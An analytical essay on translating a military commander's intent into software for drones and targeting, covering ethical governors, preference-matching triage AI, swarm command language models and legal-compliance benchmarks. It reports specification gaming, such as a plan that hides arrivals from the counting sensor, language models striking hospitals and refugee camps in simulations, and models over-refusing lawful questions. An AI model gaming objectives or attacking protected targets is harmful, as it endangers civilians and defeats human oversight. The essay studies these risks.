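In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a separate set of constraints called the *ethical governor*, named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. When the rest of a robot's software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It permits the attack only if no prohibition applies and the robot's orders require force. It then searches for a weapon and firing position that keep the expected civilian harm acceptable, and withholds fire if it finds none.

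A governor can distinguish the hospital from the depot because its prohibition on attacking hospitals blocks the strike, however highly the planning software scores it. Like any permission check, it fails if the hospital is mislabeled.

Blycha and colleagues propose a current version, in which a legal officer reviews the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, written as clauses that the software then executes. They write that this applies the commander's judgement to each engagement "at the speed of the system". More precisely, the system applies a record of an earlier judgement, since the commander hasn't considered the particular engagement. Their worked example is a search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

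Prohibitions also don't say which of the permitted attacks would best serve the commander's purpose.

### Key tasks for a drone out of contact

Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, wants to give drones a form of commander's intent that they can follow when jamming cuts their communications. He focuses on *key tasks*, which are what a force must do to reach the desired result, because they are the easiest part of intent to turn into machine instructions.

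In Corbett's fictional example, a unit launches camera drones to find enemy systems on a list of priority targets. Jamming cuts the radio link, and the drones switch to the key tasks stored before launch. They fly to each suspected location in order, compare what they see with the target list, and estimate the coordinates of any match. They then fly back towards the place where they lost contact until they can report. The drones don't attack, though Corbett acknowledges that artillery will probably use the coordinates they report to do so.

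He says that the necessary technologies exist, but that no single military drone combines them. There is also little military research on turning written intent into tasks for a machine.

The example is realistic because the drones need to do so little. But key tasks are the part of intent most like an ordinary plan. A human scout who found the suspected locations full of refugees would know this mattered to the commander and report it. A drone searching only for items on a target list would not report the refugees, and the officer directing the artillery would receive coordinates with no mention of them. Corbett notes that staff can also program in some of the information a commander needs, so they could add civilians to the search if they think of it before launch.

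Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic. A 2020 assessment gave "yes and no" as the answer to whether commander's intent could apply to machines, and they change it to "yes". They accept that a machine won't understand a mission as a person does, but argue that it can hold a "functional model" of the objectives and constraints. That was enough for their vehicle to get round a fallen tree, because someone had encoded the route, the patient and the permitted delay, but it would help less with something nobody had encoded.

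### Copying how a particular person decides

Another approach is to learn a person's preferences from their choices. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to measure how closely an algorithm matches trusted human decision-makers. DARPA (2022) explained that two experienced commanders may decide differently in the same situation when there is no single right answer.

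The first phase dealt with military medical triage, the sorting of casualties for treatment. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios in which each answer shows a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. A person's answers to such questions give a profile. Kitware, one of the contractors, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that a language model then rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and the software uses simple arithmetic to select the option closest to the person's profile.

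One of the attributes is "affiliation focus", which measures how far someone favours patients from their own unit. Suppose that treating a comrade first rates 0.9 on this scale and treating a wounded stranger first rates 0.1. The software then picks the stranger for a medic whose profile is 0.2, because 0.1 is closer, and the comrade for a medic at 0.8.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical personnel. When asked to choose which AI should decide for them, they preferred one matched to their own profile over an unmatched one in 85% of cases. But how closely an AI matched a person correlated only weakly with how much that person trusted it (about 0.23), accounting for around 5% of the variation in trust.

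These results show that software can copy some of a person's preferences and that people like the result, but not that the preferences are good. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons may determine who receives treatment first, so software that faithfully copied the medic at 0.8 could break the law. Learned preferences therefore need separate prohibitions, as SYNTHComm's weights do.

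Matching software to a person's decisions also makes that person a weaker check on it, because the software will tend to share their blind spots. That may be acceptable when it fills in for a medic who can't be reached in an emergency, but it makes the software a poor source of second opinions. Neither phase covers targeting. According to Kitware, the second phase, which began in April 2025, moves to cybersecurity and aims to let people delegate decisions to AI entirely.

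### Plain-language orders for swarms

The Pentagon is also paying for software that takes intent directly from a commander's words. In January, its Silicon Valley technology office, DIU (2026), launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles. The orders should state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

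One of the sample orders in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) is for vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. A human crew would have a fair idea of what counts as a threat, but software needs a definition precise enough to determine whether a fishing boat is one. The challenge's guidance also requires the display to show accurately whether the operator can still reach the vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

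The same article describes a separate test in which one drone led three others against simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but the company behind the software said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Viewers of the video could easily have been misled about who chose the targets.

The Pentagon said on 19 November that the orchestrator programme had advanced, but it will publish the results only when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Academic work gives a better idea of how such software performs.

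*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses small language models to turn commands into *behaviour trees*, which are branching plans built from simple actions and conditions. A conventional program then rejects any plan that is badly formed or contains an action missing from an approved list. Before further training, and with no examples in its instructions, the paper's chosen model produced no acceptable plans. After the model was trained further, the program accepted 72% of its plans without examples and 98% with two examples. These figures measure only whether the software could run a plan, so an accepted plan could still differ from what the user meant, for example by sending the swarm to the wrong building.

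In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave language models more freedom, letting six models, including GPT-5.2, run simulated drone missions from take-off to completion without human help. The models struggled to perform even simple tasks reliably, but did substantially better with planning tools and automatic prompts that corrected them. Newer models may do better without these aids.

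*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using the language model only to turn speech into structured data. Conventional algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, then do the planning. This lets a commander read and correct the structured data before anything moves.

Correction matters because ordinary language leaves so much out. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone points out that listeners use context to work out what a speaker means, whereas a programmer has to state everything. Armies reduce misunderstanding by using standard vocabulary and having the receiver read an order back. Freestone thinks such habits could make language models safer, but recommends against using the models for tasks that involve high levels of trust or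 autonomous decisions.

### One sentence, two targets

Suppose a commander gives this order at midnight: "Keep supplies from reaching the garrison before dawn, with as little harm to civilians as possible." A planning team might translate it as follows.

| Part of the intent | Translation |
|---|---|
| "Keep supplies from reaching the garrison before dawn" | Objective: maximise *P*, the chance that no supply lorry arrives by 06:00 |
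| "As little harm to civilians as possible" | Weight: subtract *w* for each expected civilian casualty, *C* |
| Unstated, but assumed | Constraints: no protected sites, and no plan with more than one expected civilian casualty |

The software then picks the permitted option with the highest score:

score = *P* − *wC*

The order doesn't give a value for *w*, the drop in the chance of success the commander would accept to avoid one expected casualty. One team sets it at 0.1, or ten percentage points, and another at 0.5.

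| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian casualties | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the fuel depot | 95% | 3 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Strike the bridge | 90% | 0.8 | **0.82** | 0.50 |
| Strike the lorry park | 75% | 0.2 | 0.73 | **0.65** |
| Wait and watch | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first team's software attacks the bridge and the second team's attacks the lorry park, because the choice of target changes at *w* = 0.25. Both teams translated the sentence faithfully. A completely literal reading of "as little harm to civilians as possible" would favour waiting, which harms nobody but probably lets the supplies through.

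If the approver sees only the winning plan, encoding the intent has narrowed the choice further. The software could instead show both plans and the value of *w* at which the winning plan changes. The commander would then choose between a bridge and a lorry park, which is far easier than choosing between 0.1 and 0.5 for *w*. This takes a minute or two before launch, and the commander's choice can guide the software after it loses contact.

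### Gaps and loopholes

No translation of a commander's intent into software covers everything the commander cares about. If a bridge carries the only road to a hospital, destroying it may kill patients over the following week, but a casualty estimate that covers only the blast won't include them. Human orders have gaps too, and subordinates fill them from training and common sense. The safest way to handle gaps in software is to program it to stop or ask a human when a situation falls outside its instructions. This works only if the software detects that the situation is unusual, and an enemy can exploit it by creating unusual situations.

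Software may also satisfy the written objective without achieving its purpose, which AI researchers call *specification gaming*. In the example, suppose a drone counts the lorries at the garrison's gate. A plan that sends this drone elsewhere records no arrivals and gets a perfect score. A search for the highest score will find such a plan if the rules allow it, even if nobody programmed the software to cheat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *WARBENCH* of a more familiar version, in which software that maximises enemy casualties or captured territory repeats old mistakes of attrition warfare.

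Developers can measure success with a separate sensor and run simulations in which people look for plans that score well but achieve nothing. These steps close only the loopholes that someone finds. An officer reading the plan might also notice an omission, such as a gate that nobody is watching.

### Who sets the weights

In the example, whoever sets *w* decides which people are in danger. This could be the commander, a staff officer, or a contractor who chose a default value two years earlier. Annett and Giordano argue that command authority should extend to configuring the system, and that responsibility should cover the architecture as well as individual decisions. Lawyers and investigators can inspect written weights, which is an advantage over a commander's unspoken priorities. But a commander can take responsibility for a weight only if they know it exists and understand what changing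 it would do.

Language models make this harder because they have no single weight to inspect. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found that three models attacked civilian targets at very different rates in the same simulated crisis, and concluded that choosing a model means choosing what legal and moral risk is acceptable. On that view, an official who buys a model may set some of the weights without knowing it.

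### Do models keep to legal limits?

Knowing the law is an easier test for a language model than following it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American manuals on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. Some models refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. Each question stated the facts and offered three answers, so the test measures whether a model can recognise a rule, but not whether it follows the rule while trying to win.

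Drinkall tested models' conduct in 90 simulations of an air war. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
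|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Two-thirds | 3.47 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so even LLaMA-3.1's strikes on civilian targets made up only about 1.4% of the maximum. But when software makes hundreds of decisions, a low rate per decision can still produce a violation in most wars. The expected civilian harm per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a short test would have missed.

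The menu was artificial, since no planning tool needs an option to bomb refugee camps, and the three models are now old. Removing such options would have prevented every one of these violations, which is a strong argument for hard constraints. But the menu identified the hospitals and camps, whereas the target records in Minab were apparently out of date, so a rule against striking schools would not have helped there.

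Li and colleagues tested models on 136 scenarios that were based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and checked by experts in military law. The leading commercial models mostly kept to the law, but small models designed to run on limited hardware broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Performance fell sharply when the researchers withheld information or compressed the models to save memory. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

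This is a problem for encoded intent because a drone needs stored intent most when jamming cuts it off from larger computers, and it must then rely on whatever model fits on board. CommandSwarm, for example, used small models compressed in the same way. The results support using the language model before launch, when a larger model is available and a person can check the translation, rather than in the drone's decision to attack.

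### Knowing what an AI intends

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that having humans in the loop of an AI war is an illusion. He describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the weapon fires. If he is right, writing down the commander's intent doesn't close this gap, because a model trained on that intent may have learned something else and the overseer can't tell.

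One reply is that overseers don't need to know what the software intends, or whether it intends anything. An officer who authorises a cruise missile must know its accuracy, its limits and how it tends to fail, but doesn't have to understand its guidance algorithm. Developers could measure the same things for each part of a targeting system, and militaries could require each part to outperform the people who now do that job. For example, developers could test a tool that flags old target records by counting how many it catches from a set of entries known to be outdated.

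This reply is persuasive for narrow tools with checkable answers, but less so for software that chooses among plans, where experts may disagree about the right answer and the worst failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 trials under conditions like those of the war without a failure, whereas Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model. Maoz's concern also applies in any situation that the tests didn't cover, because predicting the software's behavior there requires some idea of what it is trying to achieve.

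A planner that uses a written formula narrows this gap, since anyone with access can read the objective and work out what it favours. With a language model, testers have to rely mostly on observing its behaviour. The comparison with a missile also assumes that the product stays the same after testing. A new version of the model or a different value of *w* can change which target the software picks, so the old test results may no longer apply.
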